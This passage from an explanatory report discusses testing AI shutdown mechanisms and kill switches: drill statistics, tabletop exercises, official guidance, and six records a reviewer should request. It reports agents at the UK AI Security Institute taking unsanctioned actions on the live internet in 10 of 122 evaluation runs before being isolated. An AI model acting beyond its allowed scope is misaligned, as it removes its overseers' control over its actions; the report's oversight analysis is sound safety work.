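Khan found at least one defect in every framework, which is good evidence that tests of this kind find defects. There is much less evidence that regular drills prevent harm. Homeland Security Newswire and Tsipursky argue for drills but don't report the results of any. By the same arithmetic as for interlocks, the chance of a failed stop could still be as high as about 14% after 20 drills without a failure, and that limit applies only to the arrangements of agents that the drills covered.

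Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a real shutdown at the UK AI Security Institute, where agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 evaluation runs. After staff detected unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That was apparently fast enough in this case, but an hour would be far too slow for an agent making payments, and one success doesn't show whether practice helped.

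Tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined incident, can expose confusion about who decides, but they can't show whether a switch works. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants planned the US government's response to a cyberattack by rogue agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent.

Official guidance is still developing. The October 2026 practices recommend drills and, after an incident, checking that shutdown mechanisms work before agents restart. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update to its general incident-response guidelines as future work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. Drills would matter even more in those cases because no person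 would be involved in the shutdown to notice if it failed.

### Records a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who didn't build the interlock can judge much of it from six records:

- the time budget, with the source of each delay and the worst behaviour it assumes from the controller
- measured stop times and distances, including the longest, with the load and software version for each test
- spurious trips for each arm or agent, with their causes where known
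- the bypass log, showing who disabled what, why, and when protection returned
- a list of shared dependencies, such as weights, calibration files, power supplies and credentials
- drill results, including failed and inconclusive drills and what the site changed afterwards
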